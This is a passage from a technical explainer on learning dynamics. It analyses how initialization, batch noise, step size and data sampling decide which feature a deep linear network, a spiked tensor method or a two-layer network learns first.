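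Fully connected deep linear networks resemble the N = 2 case in this respect. If the weaker mode gets ahead and builds a strong connection through the middle layers, the stronger mode can use that connection too. It then needs only its own weights in the first and last layers, which grow faster than the weaker mode's because its signal is stronger. If each mode had separate weights, the stronger mode couldn't use the weaker mode's middle connection.

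*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* proves that, as the initialization scale goes to zero, networks with two or three weight matrices leave the origin along the strongest mode with probability one. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights and a target with a single largest singular value. For deeper networks it guarantees a probability of at least one half, because the proof can't rule out that training gets stuck at a saddle. The true probability is conjectured to be one there as well. The theorem covers only which mode is learned first, and the order of the later ones remains a conjecture.

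This limit helps little when two strengths are close. While the modes share a middle connection and the weights grow from size ε to ordinary size, the stronger mode's weights grow by a factor about (1/ε)^δ times larger than the weaker mode's. For a gap of 5% and ε = 0.001, this ratio is 1.4. Initial overlaps are products of two such weights, so the ratio for overlaps is 2.0, the same as with one hidden layer. This rough calculation suggests that in fully connected deep linear networks, too, shrinking the initial weights makes the order more certain only logarithmically.

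### What random weights do in deeper networks

Turning that estimate into a rate of order reversals is harder for a deeper network than for one with a single hidden layer, whose directions turn towards the modes early. Lampinen and Ganguli compared randomly initialized networks with one and three hidden layers on modes of strength 6, 4 and 2. Stronger modes aligned sooner in both, but alignment was much slower in the deeper networks and finished only at about the time the mode's learned strength rose. Because the modes are still aligning as they grow, the overlaps measured at the start may be a poor guide to which mode is ahead during that growth.

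Alignment does seem to happen eventually. In one example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), the last weight matrix started at zero and the others at 0.01 times different orthogonal matrices, so neighbouring layers were misaligned. Gradient descent on a 100 × 100 target aligned their singular vectors after some steps. However, orthogonal matrices stretch every direction equally, so this initialization is less random than one with Gaussian weights.

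A network's effective depth can also be smaller than its number of layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed networks with smooth nonlinearities in which only the first few layers start with small weights, of size ε. The time to leave the origin grows as ln(1/ε) if two layers start small, and as ε^(−(k − 2)) if k ≥ 3 layers do. These laws match those of the model with adjustable depth, with N replaced by the number of small layers. For example, a ten-layer network with two small layers follows the logarithmic law.

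Rawal and DeWeese also found a case in which depth doesn't produce a sequence. If the network has a single output, all the features in their target begin to grow together, in proportions that the target and the input data fix in advance. There is therefore no order for the seed to reverse when the network first leaves the origin.

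## When does a random head start outweigh signal strength in nonlinear models?

A random head start can outweigh signal strength when a feature's percentage growth rate rises with its size, as it does in deep linear networks with separate weights for each feature. The same can happen in two nonlinear models that theorists have analyzed in detail: a search for hidden directions in noisy arrays of numbers, and a two-layer network that learns a sum of simple functions. Each model has a whole number that, like depth in the linear case, controls how much the head start matters. When this number is 2, strength decides the order unless two strengths are close, but when it is 3 or more, the model often learns a weaker feature first, even if its signal is only half as strong.

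### Hidden directions in noisy arrays

A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. In the spiked tensor problem, the tensor is the sum of random noise and a few simple patterns. Each pattern is built from a hidden unit vector v, called a spike, in a space of high dimension d. For p = 3, a spike of signal strength λ adds λvᵢvⱼvₖ to the entry with indices i, j and k. The spikes are perpendicular to one another, and the task is to find them starting from a random guess.

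The initial overlap c of a guess with a spike is the cosine of the angle between them. When the dimension d is large, a random guess is almost perpendicular to any given spike, so c is typically about 1/√d.

The power method improves a guess in a way that resembles the early phase of training in a linear network. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied it for tensors in *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*. Apart from noise, each step changes the guess's overlap with a spike from c to λc^(p − 1), then rescales all the overlaps by a common factor.

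Suppose two spikes have strengths 1.2 and 1, and the guess starts with 1.5 times as much overlap with the weaker spike as with the stronger one. For p = 2, every step divides this ratio by 1.2, so it goes from 1.5 to 1.25, 1.04 and 0.87, and the guess always ends up at the stronger spike. For p = 3, every step squares the ratio before dividing it by 1.2, so it goes from 1.5 to 1.9, 2.9, 7.2 and 43, and the guess ends up at the weaker spike. If the ratio had started at 1.1, it would have fallen to 1.01, 0.85 and 0.60. For p = 3, the guess ends up at the weaker spike only if the starting ratio is above 1.2.

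For p ≥ 3, the guess converges to the spike with the largest initial value of λ|c|^(p − 2). Huang and colleagues used this rule to derive the probability that a random guess ends at each spike. They tested the formula for p = 3 and a strength ratio of 1.2, with 1,000 random starts in each of six dimensions from 50 to 800. The formula predicts that 44% of runs find the weaker spike, but the simulations gave 38% to 42% across the six dimensions. The gap may arise because they set the strengths around the threshold at which the method begins to work, while their theorem assumes strengths well above it.

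### Several guesses at once

Power iteration with one guess finds only one spike, so it can't show an order of learning. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) trained as many guesses as there are spikes and kept the guesses perpendicular to one another. They used online stochastic gradient descent, which takes a fresh noisy array at every step.

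Their loss function gives guess j a weight equal to the jth strength, λⱼ. In suitable time units, the overlap cᵢⱼ between spike i and guess j therefore starts to grow as

dcᵢⱼ/dt = p λᵢλⱼ cᵢⱼ^(p − 1).

For p = 2 this is exponential growth, and the time to reach ordinary size is about ln(1/cᵢⱼ)/(2λᵢλⱼ), where cᵢⱼ now stands for the initial overlap. Chance enters only through a logarithm, as it does with one hidden layer. For p ≥ 3 the time is proportional to

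1 / (λᵢλⱼ cᵢⱼ^(p − 2)),

so chance enters through a power. The model with adjustable depth has the same two kinds of escape time. Its N corresponds to p, and its single weight w corresponds to the overlap.

The pair with the shortest time comes first, which leads to the rule that Ben Arous and colleagues call greedy maximum selection. The rule uses a table of λᵢλⱼcᵢⱼ^(p − 2) for every spike and every guess. The largest entry gives the first spike found and the guess that finds it. After that entry's row and column are removed, the largest remaining entry gives the next pair, and this repeats until the table is empty.

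In this example, p = 3 and the strengths are 3, 2 and 1. The second factor in each cell is an invented initial overlap, in multiples of 1/√d.

| | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Guess 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike of strength 3 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 |
| Spike of strength 2 | 6 × 1.5 = 9.0 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Spike of strength 1 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

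The largest entry is 9.0, so guess 1 finds the spike of strength 2 first. With that row and column removed, the largest entry is 3.3, and guess 3 finds the strongest spike. Guess 2 then finds the weakest. The strongest spike is found second even though none of the overlaps is unusual for random weights.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that for p ≥ 3 the guesses recover the spikes in this order whatever the spikes' strengths, with a probability that tends to one as d grows. The result requires the number of noisy arrays to be large compared with d^(p − 2) ln d. If p is odd, overlaps that start negative stay near zero, and the rule excludes them. If p is even, a guess with a negative overlap converges to the negative of the spike.

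The selection crosses out the winner's row and column because once guess 1 points along a spike, it cannot overlap with other spikes, and no other guess can point along that spike while staying perpendicular to guess 1. The other overlaps in that row and column start shrinking well before this, when the winning overlap is still only about d^(−(p − 2)/(2p)). Overlaps outside that row and column barely change. They may fall by at most about (ln d)/d, which is far less than their typical size of 1/√d, so the later rounds of the selection can use the overlaps from the start of training.

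The same rule holds without fresh noise at every step. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Permutation Recovery of Spikes in Noisy High-Dimensional Tensor Estimation*, proved it for gradient flow on a fixed set of arrays, though their proof needs more data to cover the spikes after the first. With the data fixed, the order depends only on the initial guesses.

### How much stronger must a signal be?

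A large enough difference in strength overrides the initial overlaps even for p ≥ 3. The theorem on separated strengths by Ben Arous and colleagues assumes that all overlaps start positive. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 1/η in the limit of large d, that each guess finds its own spike and that the spikes appear from strongest to weakest. The condition is that every strength exceeds the next by a factor of at least

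(24/√(2π) · η √(ln η))^(p − 2).

For 90% confidence, η is 10. The factor for p = 3 is then 9.57 × 10 × 1.52, or about 145. For p = 4 it is the square of this, about 21,000.

These factors are sufficient but far from necessary. For two spikes and p = 3, applying greedy maximum selection directly to Gaussian overlaps gives 90% confidence at a strength ratio of about 9. This figure is derived from the selection rule and is not a published result.

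The guarantee also requires more than the right order, because guess 1 must be the one that finds the strongest spike. If guess 2 finds that spike first, the guarantee fails but the order is not reversed. At a ratio of 9, about half of the failures are of this kind, so the weaker spike comes first in only about 5% of runs. At a ratio of 145, it comes first in about 0.3%.

Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations with three spikes of strengths 3, 2 and 1 in 500 dimensions. For p = 2, each guess found its corresponding spike, but for p = 3 the guesses found a permutation of the spikes. Their gradient-flow simulation for p = 3, with the same strengths in 1,000 dimensions, also ended in a permutation.

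These plots show individual runs, not how often each outcome occurs. Under the selection rule, if all nine overlaps start positive, the strongest of these three spikes comes first in about two-thirds of runs for p = 3. A different seed could therefore easily have produced a plot in which the strongest spike came first.

### Close strengths when p is 2

For p = 2, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the guesses recover the spikes from strongest to weakest if each strength exceeds the next by any constant factor, even 1.01. The probability of this again approaches one only as d grows, which is an important limitation here.

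An overlap has to grow by a factor of about √d to reach ordinary size. In that time, as with one hidden layer, the stronger of two spikes gains an extra factor, here d^(δ/2) for a relative gap δ. For any fixed gap, this factor exceeds every plausible random head start once d is large enough, but it grows very slowly with d. At a gap of 5% it is 1.17 in 500 dimensions and 1.41 in a million. Random overlaps often differ by more than that, so the seed still strongly affects the order at such gaps. Consistent with this, the proof requires ln d to exceed a bound that involves the inverse of the gap.

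The theorem doesn't cover gaps that shrink as the dimension grows. Ben Arous and colleagues left this case to future work in 2024, and in August 2026 the latest version of their companion paper, *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization*, still listed it as unexplored. For exactly equal strengths, they prove only that the guesses find the space the spikes span. A heuristic estimate that treats the overlaps as growing independently suggests where the boundary should lie. The extra factor d^(δ/2) is comparable to a typical random head start when δ is of order 1/ln d, so smaller gaps should leave the order mostly to chance.

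The closest later result is in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks whose neurons square their input, with target strengths that follow the power law λⱼ = j^(−α). In the limit of large d, the network learns each direction at a time proportional to 1/λⱼ, so strength alone determines the timing. The relative gap between neighbouring strengths is about α/j, so neighbours are nearly equal when j is large. But the theorem describes learning times in the limit and doesn't give how often close neighbours are learned out of order in a network of a given size.

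### The same rule in a two-layer network

Tensor problems are a simplified stand-in for neural networks, and the whole number that replaces p in a network comes from the shape of its nonlinear function. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, considered a target function of the form

f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + …

The input x is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, the hidden directions v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors, and the coefficients a₁, a₂, … are the signal strengths. The function σ, called the link, is the same for every direction, and the network is a sum of neurons that also use it. Each neuron has one weight vector. Its direction determines what the neuron responds to, and its squared length determines how much the neuron contributes to the output. Training starts from very short weight vectors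 in random directions and uses one fresh example per step to reduce the squared error.

The key property of the link is its information exponent. A link can be written as a weighted sum of a constant and the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero weight in this sum. It is 2 for z² − 1 and 4 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

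If a neuron has overlap c with a hidden direction, the correlation between their degree-k parts is proportional to cᵏ. Initial overlaps are tiny, so the lowest degree, called the information exponent, dominates at first. When k is this exponent, the gradient makes c grow at a rate proportional to c^(k − 1), as in the tensor problem with k in place of p. The networks that Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues studied have an exponent of 2. Ren and colleagues covered even links with exponents of 4 and above.

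For a pure fourth-degree link, the early growth follows

d(c²)/dt = 8a c⁴, which gives c²(t) = 1 / (1/c²(0) − 8at).

The right side becomes infinite at time 1/(8a c²(0)). In a real network, the growth levels off as the neuron aligns with the direction, but this happens so soon after that time that the formula still gives the learning time. If a is 1 and c² starts at 0.001, as is typical in 1,000 dimensions, the learning time is 125. Halfway through, c² has only doubled to 0.002, but by 99% of the learning time it has reached 0.1, and alignment follows almost immediately. The error therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

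Ren and colleagues proved a general version for links with exponent k = 2I. The number of training steps until a neuron learns its direction, which they call the emergence time, is

T = 1 / (4I(I − 1) b² a η c^(2I − 2)).

In this formula, b is the weight of the lowest-degree polynomial in the link, η is the learning rate and c is the neuron's initial overlap with the direction. For the fourth-degree link, I is 2 and b is 1, which gives the 8 in the simpler formula. Doubling the strength halves the emergence time, as does increasing the initial overlap by 41%.

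The order again follows greedy maximum selection, a name Ren and colleagues took from the tensor work. Each pair of a neuron and a direction gets the score a·c^(k − 2). The pair with the highest score has the shortest emergence time, so that neuron learns that direction first. The rule then removes that neuron and direction and selects the highest-scoring remaining pair. The score contains only one strength, while the score in the tensor problem had two, because the neurons here have no weights fixed in advance.

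### Why learned directions drop out

The squared error keeps two neurons from both moving to the strongest direction, even though nothing in this network forces them to stay perpendicular. Until a neuron points along a hidden direction, its weight vector stays very short and contributes almost nothing to the output. Once the neuron points along one, its squared length grows quickly until it matches the strength a. The network then reproduces that term of the target, so the remaining error no longer contains it, and other neurons that were moving towards the same direction lose the gradient that was pulling them.

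Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation, after a tensor decomposition method that subtracts each component after finding it. The effect depends on the loss function. Earlier analyses trained the first layer with a correlation loss, which measures agreement with the target but doesn't account for what the network already outputs. Under that loss, neurons keep moving toward directions the network has already learned, so it needs enough neurons for some to start unusually close to the weak directions if it is to find those too. One such analysis required the number of neurons to grow exponentially with the inverse of the weakest signal strength.

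The selection rule is exact only in very high dimensions, because two pairs may have nearly equal scores and the winner must finish before the runner-up has grown much. Ren and colleagues therefore assume that the dimension d is large compared with the inverse eighth power of a small margin, and that the learning rate is small enough to preserve that margin. For 100 neurons, 10 directions and a 10% chance of failure, the margin is about one millionth, so d must be at least about 10⁴⁸. The predicted emergence times probably hold approximately in much smaller networks. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 directions, the error fell at roughly the predicted rate. This supports the overall timetable but doesn't test which of two close directions came first.

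### One neuron choosing between two directions

The selection rule lets us calculate how often a weaker direction is learned first. The simplest case has one neuron, a fourth-degree link and two hidden directions whose strengths have ratio r. Ren and colleagues don't give the probability for this case, but it follows directly from their equations.

Let c₁ be the neuron's overlap with the stronger direction and c₂ its overlap with the weaker one, and set the weaker strength to 1. Keeping track of direction alone adds a correction to both growth equations, but this correction is the same for both and cancels in their ratio:

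d ln(c₂²/c₁²)/dt = 8(c₂² − r c₁²).

If |c₂/c₁| starts above √r, then c₂² is larger than r c₁² and the right side is positive. The ratio c₂²/c₁² therefore rises, which keeps the right side positive, and the neuron goes to the weaker direction. If |c₂/c₁| starts below √r, the neuron goes to the stronger direction.

In high dimensions, c₁ and c₂ are nearly independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance. Plotted as a point in the plane, they are equally likely to lie at any angle. The weaker direction wins if the line from the origin to the point makes an angle of more than arctan √r with the axis of the stronger one. Since that angle is uniform between 0 and π/2, the probability is

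1 − (2/π) arctan(√r).

| Strength ratio | Runs in which the neuron goes to the weaker direction |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 49% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 6% |

A 5% advantage in strength has almost no effect, and even with a tenfold advantage, the neuron goes to the weaker direction in one run out of five. Huang and colleagues' formula for power iteration, a different algorithm, gives the same probabilities when p is 4. Strength matters less at a higher information exponent. With an exponent of 6, √r becomes the fourth root of r, and the neuron goes to the weaker direction in about 45% of runs at a strength ratio of 2.

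If a network has only one neuron and that neuron aligns with the weaker direction, it never switches to the stronger one, because its overlap with the stronger direction is then zero and stays zero.

### Why more neurons help only slowly

A network with m neurons has m chances to start close to each direction. It first learns the direction with the larger product of signal strength and best squared overlap. Whether a random head start outweighs signal strength therefore depends on how much the best of the m overlaps varies between seeds.

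For Gaussian overlaps, the largest of m squared overlaps is about (2 ln m)/d, with a standard deviation of about 2.6/d that hardly depends on m. Its relative standard deviation is therefore roughly 1.3/ln m, which is 28% for 100 neurons and still 14% for 10,000. This variation shrinks much faster with m in a linear network with one hidden layer, where the overlap is a sum over all neurons, and is only 1.4% for 10,000 neurons.

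The next table gives the probability that the weaker of two directions is learned first, again for the fourth-degree link. Like the single-neuron formula, these values follow from the selection rule with independent Gaussian overlaps and are not published results.

| Neurons | Strength ratio 1.05 | Strength ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 39% |
| 10 | 48% | 19% |
| 100 | 45% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.6% |
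| 10,000 | 40% | below 0.1% |

When one signal is twice as strong as the other, adding neurons makes the network reliably learn the stronger one first, because a wide network's largest initial overlaps with the two signals rarely differ by a factor of two. Adding neurons helps little when the strengths are close. For a small relative gap δ, a network with m neurons learns the weaker signal first with probability roughly 1/(1 + m^δ). At a gap of 5%, reducing that probability to 10% would take more than 10¹⁹ neurons.

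This explains why we can predict roughly when a network will learn each direction but not the exact order. Ren and colleagues show that when strengths fall off as j^(−β), the network learns the jth direction after a time proportional to j^β, up to logarithmic factors. With β = 0.8, the value in their simulation, the first direction is about 40 times as strong as the hundredth, so a wide network will almost always learn it earlier. The tenth and eleventh differ in strength by only 8%, so their order depends largely on the seed.

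### When the initial weights are not small

All these calculations assume that the network's output is negligible while the neurons search, so that each neuron grows independently. The usual initialization doesn't satisfy this assumption. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, analysed a similar two-layer network whose weight vectors start with length about 1. Its output is substantial from the first step, so each neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons.

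The network still learns in stages. It first matches the average value of the target, then uses the second-degree part to find the space that contains the hidden directions, and finally separates the individual directions with parts of degree 4 and above. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the training procedure they analyse, the error falls in this sequence with high probability, so the order of the degrees does not depend on the seed.

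But the mechanism within each stage is different. After the first stage, the total squared length of the weight vectors is nearly fixed, so neurons that point towards a hidden direction can grow only while others shrink. A neuron's success therefore depends on the other neurons as well as on its own initial overlap, but the score a·c^(k − 2) leaves the other neurons out. Zhou and colleagues treat only targets in which every direction has the same strength, so their theorem doesn't show whether unequal strengths would still follow greedy maximum selection, or whether the interaction between neurons would give the stronger direction a larger advantage.

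## How do the learning rate, batch noise and the data sample affect the order?

Batch noise can reverse the order in which a network learns two modes with nearly equal signal strengths, even in a wide network, where random initial weights alone almost never would. A new data sample can also reverse the order, because it changes the signal strengths. The learning rate matters mainly because it controls how much batch noise builds up. Without that noise, it hardly affects which mode a linear network learns first.

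### How batch noise acts on a mode

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples, which introduces random errors relative to the gradient over all possible data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives an equation for each mode that adds the random changes caused by these errors to the mode's usual growth. The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, that every batch is newly sampled, that the modes stay separate, and that each mode is equally strong in every layer. The desired outputs may contain label noise, which is random error with standard deviation σ.

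Let u again be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode of signal strength s. If the network has L weight matrices and learning rate η, the variance of the kicks to u per unit of time is

D = (η/b) L² (2(s − u)² + σ²) u^(4(L − 1)/L),

where one unit of time is 1/η training steps. The middle factor, 2(s − u)² + σ², is the variance of what a single example indicates about the mode. The last factor appears because the gradient passes through the mode's own weights, so a mode with tiny weights receives only tiny kicks.

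With one hidden layer, L is 2 and the last factor is u². While the mode is small, its growth and the standard deviation of the kicks are then both proportional to u. Each kick therefore changes u by a random percentage, and ln u takes a random walk on top of its steady climb. The kicks are largest relative to u at the start, so most of the random walk happens while both modes are still far too small to affect the error. Without label noise, the kicks are largest in absolute size when the mode is half-learned.

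The experiments accompanying this equation used linear networks with 12 inputs and 12 outputs, usually with two or four weight matrices and trained on one example per step at a learning rate of 0.005. The target's modes had strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and the networks still learned them in decreasing order of strength. As the formula predicts, the peak noise along each mode was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size.

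This supports the formula, but it is weak evidence about nearly equal strengths because the relative gaps were 43% and 75%. For the two-layer networks, the chance of a reversal between the first two modes is under 1% by the estimate below, so a few runs would almost certainly have shown the usual order.

### Adding batch noise to the reversal probability

The random walk can be added to the head start that comes from the initial weights. While a mode is small, the kicks to ln u have variance 4(η/b)(2s² + σ²) per unit of time. Growing from u₀ to ordinary size takes a time of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s). Multiplying the two gives the variance that one mode collects, and two modes of similar strength collect twice as much between them, because kicks to separate modes are uncorrelated under the same assumptions. Batch noise therefore adds about

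4(η/b)(2s + σ²/s) ln(s/u₀)

to the variance of the log-lead. The initial weights contribute 4/h, where h is the number of hidden neurons. If the total is close to normally distributed, the probability of an order reversal is

Φ( −[δ ln(s/u₀) − ln(1 + δ)] / √(4/h + 4(η/b)(2s + σ²/s) ln(s/u₀)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This estimate follows from the published noise formula but is not itself a published result.

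With a learning rate of 0.032 and batches of 32 examples, η/b is 0.001. If s is 1, u₀ is one millionth and σ is zero, batch noise contributes 4 × 0.001 × 2 × 13.8, or 0.11, to the variance. In a network with 100 hidden neurons, the initial weights contribute only 0.04, so the combined standard deviation is 0.39. At a gap of 5%, the weaker mode needs a log-lead of 0.64, which is 1.65 standard deviations. About 5% of runs therefore reverse the order, compared with fewer than 0.1% without batch noise.

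| Relative gap | 10 hidden neurons | 100 hidden neurons | 1,000 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 37% | 35% |
| 5% | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.007% |

With batch noise, widening the network no longer makes the order certain. At a gap of 1%, a network with 1,000 neurons would reverse the order in only 2% of runs if the initial weights were the only source of randomness, but batch noise raises this to 35%. In this example, the two sources contribute equally at about 36 neurons, and batch noise matters more in wider networks.

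Label noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the 5% figure for 100 neurons to about 8%. A smaller u₀ lowers the figure, because the log-lead that the weaker mode needs grows in proportion to ln(s/u₀), while the standard deviation of the batch noise grows only with the square root of ln(s/u₀). Reducing u₀ to 10⁻¹² lowers the figure from 5% to about 0.5%. With the η/b of 0.005 used in the experiments above, but with u₀ at 10⁻⁶, the figure would be about 20%.

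These percentages are rough. They slightly overstate the batch noise, which weakens as a mode approaches its final strength. They also leave out a second effect of noise, a systematic push on u. When L is 2, the published formula for this push gives a nonzero value at u = 0, which is 2(η/b)s without label noise. But a mode with zero weights has no gradient and so no noise, so the formula needs checking. A direct calculation for two layers instead gives a push of (η/b)(2(s − u)² + σ²)u. As a percentage of u, this push is almost the same for two close modes, so it barely affects their order.

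The assumption that the modes stay separate is a more serious limitation. In the experiments, most of the unwanted connections between one mode's input and another mode's output stayed small, but a few rose sharply while the network was learning the modes they linked. The largest was between the two strongest modes. Learning was also much slower than the continuous-time equation predicted in one comparison, with real training taking about 200 time units to learn every mode and a simulation of the equation taking about 30.

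### When noise restores the order instead

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) point out in *From Parallel to Sequential* that zero-mean noise leaves gradient flow unchanged in expectation. This is consistent with frequent reversals in the order of learning, because each run follows one particular sequence of random noise, which is as likely to help the weaker mode as the stronger one.

With the optimizer Muon, noise also changes the average. Muon's idealized update makes all singular values of the gradient matrix equal, which is why it removes the strongest-first order when batches are full. In the model that Jacobs and Burkholz analyse, the update for each mode depends only on the sign of s − u plus noise. When the noise is large, this sign is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and the excess is proportional to s − u. After a change of time units, the average growth is

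du/dt = √u (s − u).

The equation again includes the signal strength, so stronger modes again grow faster. This matches the paper's simulations of matrix reconstruction, in which the modes appeared one after another with small batches and rose together with full batches.

The initial weights matter much less here than under gradient descent. Solving the equation from a tiny initial overlap gives a half-learning time of about 1.76/√s. A 5% gap in strength changes this time by 2.4%, but doubling an initial overlap of one millionth shortens it by only 0.05%. In the average dynamics, ordinary random differences in initial overlap therefore can't reverse the order of two modes whose strengths differ by 5%. But individual runs follow the average only in the limit of a small learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, the random signs differ from seed to seed and still add randomness.

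Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a vision transformer and a language model with 162 million parameters. Smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, meaning they relied on fewer directions. In the language model, at a fixed learning rate, the effective rank was about 0.6% lower with the smallest batch than with one four times as large. These measurements fit the idea that noise restores a preference for strong features, but they don't show which features the models learned first.

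### Does the step size matter without noise?

If every step uses the whole dataset, training has no batch noise and only the size of the steps can differ from gradient flow. In a two-layer linear network with balanced weights, one step multiplies a small mode by (1 + ηs)². The stronger mode always has the larger factor, so from equal starts it gets ahead at any learning rate in this early phase. For the weaker mode to catch up, its log-lead must exceed

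ln(s/u₀) × [ln(1 + η(1 + δ)s)/ln(1 + ηs) − 1].

For very small steps, the square bracket equals δ, which recovers the earlier rule. With ηs at 0.1 and a gap of 5%, the bracket is 4.8%, so even these fairly large steps reduce the required head start by only about a twentieth. This calculation is also derived here from the update rule, not taken from a published theorem.

The published theorems have much stricter conditions. The proof of sequential learning in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* assumes that the learning rate is below several limits. For two close modes, the tightest is

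η < δ/(2s),

where s is the weaker strength. At s = 1 and a gap of 5%, the learning rate must be below 0.025. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien explain that steps larger than the gap would prevent the algorithm from distinguishing some components.

The growth factors, however, suggest that the stronger mode still grows faster with larger steps if the modes start equal. The proof confines each mode between a slow and a fast estimate of its growth, and the distance between these estimates increases with η². Once the steps are too large compared with the gap, the estimates for neighbouring modes overlap and the proof no longer separates them. The condition is sufficient for sequential learning, but breaking it doesn't imply that the order reverses.

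Gissin and colleagues use a similar method in their Theorem 3, which extends their results on stage separation to gradient descent with N = 2. It assumes a learning rate of at most c/σ₁*, where σ₁* is the largest strength in the model and c is below 0.83. Take the stronger of the two features to be the strongest overall, and let r be the ratio of their strengths. With the same 90% and 10% thresholds as before, the largest starting value that allows separate stages, as a fraction of the weaker strength, lies between

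(1/18) (1/(162r))^(1/(A − 1))  and  (1/9) (1/81)^(1/(B − 1)),

with

A = ln(1 − c + c²) / ln(1 − c/r − c²/(4r²))

B = ln(1 − c − c²/4) / ln(1 − c/r + c²/r²).

As c goes to zero, A and B both approach r, and the exponent again has the gap in its denominator. The starting values therefore still need to be exponentially small when the steps are finite.

For a strength ratio of 1.05, very small steps give bounds of about 10⁻⁴⁶ and 10⁻³⁹. At c = 0.01 the bounds are 10⁻⁶¹ and 10⁻³¹, and above c = 0.039 the lower bound gives no guarantee because A falls below 1. The gap between the bounds widens mostly because of the estimates in the proof, since the real growth factors hardly change at such step sizes. Like Theorem 2, this result concerns only how well the stages separate, not which feature is learned first.

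Much larger learning rates can make training oscillate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* describes a three-layer network whose loss fell in jumps and then oscillated because the singular values of its layers oscillated. The oscillations began as the network left its first saddle. By then the first mode to be learned is already determined, but later modes must grow while earlier ones oscillate around their final values. The theorems above exclude this regime, so they don't establish the order of those later modes.

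### Why close competitors need a much smaller learning rate

In the nonlinear network that Ren and colleagues studied, the first neuron and hidden direction to align are the pair with the largest product of signal strength and a power of initial overlap. Their proof that noise doesn't change this result requires the learning rate to shrink with the square of the gap between competing products.

The reason is easiest to see for a fourth-degree link, where the product is ac², a is the signal strength and c is the overlap. Training uses one fresh example per step, and each example shifts c by a random amount of order η. This shift doesn't shrink when c is small, unlike the random shifts to a mode in the linear model. In d dimensions, c² starts at about 1/d, so its random change per step has a standard deviation of about η/√d.

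Random changes add up like a random walk, so their total after T steps is about η√(T/d). Finding a direction takes roughly d/(ηa) steps, so the total by then is about √(η/a).

Suppose the best pair leads its closest rival by a relative gap g. The noise must then stay below a fraction g of the initial squared overlap, or g/d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(η/a) < g/d gives

η < a g² / d².

Earlier analyses of a single hidden direction only had to keep the noise below about half the initial squared overlap, which gives the learning time to within a constant factor. That isn't accurate enough to predict which of two pairs is learned first. If their predicted times differ by 1%, a 50% error in either could reverse the order.

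A smaller learning rate helps because the search takes more steps and averages over more examples. However, halving the gap requires a quarter of the learning rate and therefore four times as many fresh examples. Weak directions need even more examples, since they take longer to find and the noise has more time to build up. Ren and colleagues set the learning rate according to the weakest direction the network is meant to learn, so that still weaker ones don't slow training further.

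Their full theorem has to guarantee every relevant comparison between pairs at once. In the earlier example with 100 neurons and 10 directions, the margin of about one millionth contributes a factor of 10⁻¹² to the permitted learning rate, making it far smaller than the rates used in practice. At a larger learning rate, the theorem no longer guarantees the order, and pairs whose products are nearly equal can switch order depending on the sequence of examples. Pairs whose products are far apart should usually keep their order.

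The estimate for linear networks also depends on the square of the gap, δ. Without label noise, η/b must be below about δ² ln(s/u₀)/(8s) for the batch noise to stay below the log-lead that the weaker mode needs. For a gap of 5% and u₀ of one millionth, this limit is about 0.004. It has no factor of 1/d² because the batch noise in the linear model shrinks along with the mode.

### When the dataset changes

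The calculations so far take the signal strengths as given, but in practice they come from a finite set of examples and vary slightly from sample to sample. As Saxe and colleagues note, when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the input-output correlation matrix contains everything about the dataset that affects learning in a linear network, so a new sample can change the order only by changing this matrix.

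Write M for the matrix that unlimited data would give and M + E for the measured one. Weyl's inequality, a standard result on matrix perturbations, bounds the change in every singular value:

|measured sₖ − true sₖ| ≤ ‖E‖,

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the error matrix. If two true strengths differ by more than 2‖E‖, the sampling error can't close the gap between them.

This guarantee is conservative because it covers the worst possible effect of the error on the two modes. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and label noise of standard deviation 1, and the inputs are exactly uncorrelated within the sample. Each entry of E then has a standard deviation of 0.01, while ‖E‖ is about 0.2, so the bound guarantees the order only if the strengths differ by more than 0.4. But to a first approximation, a mode's strength changes only by the part of E that lies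 along that mode, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two strengths then has a standard deviation of about 0.014. For strengths near 1, sampling error becomes important at gaps of around 1.4%, or around 5% with only 800 examples.

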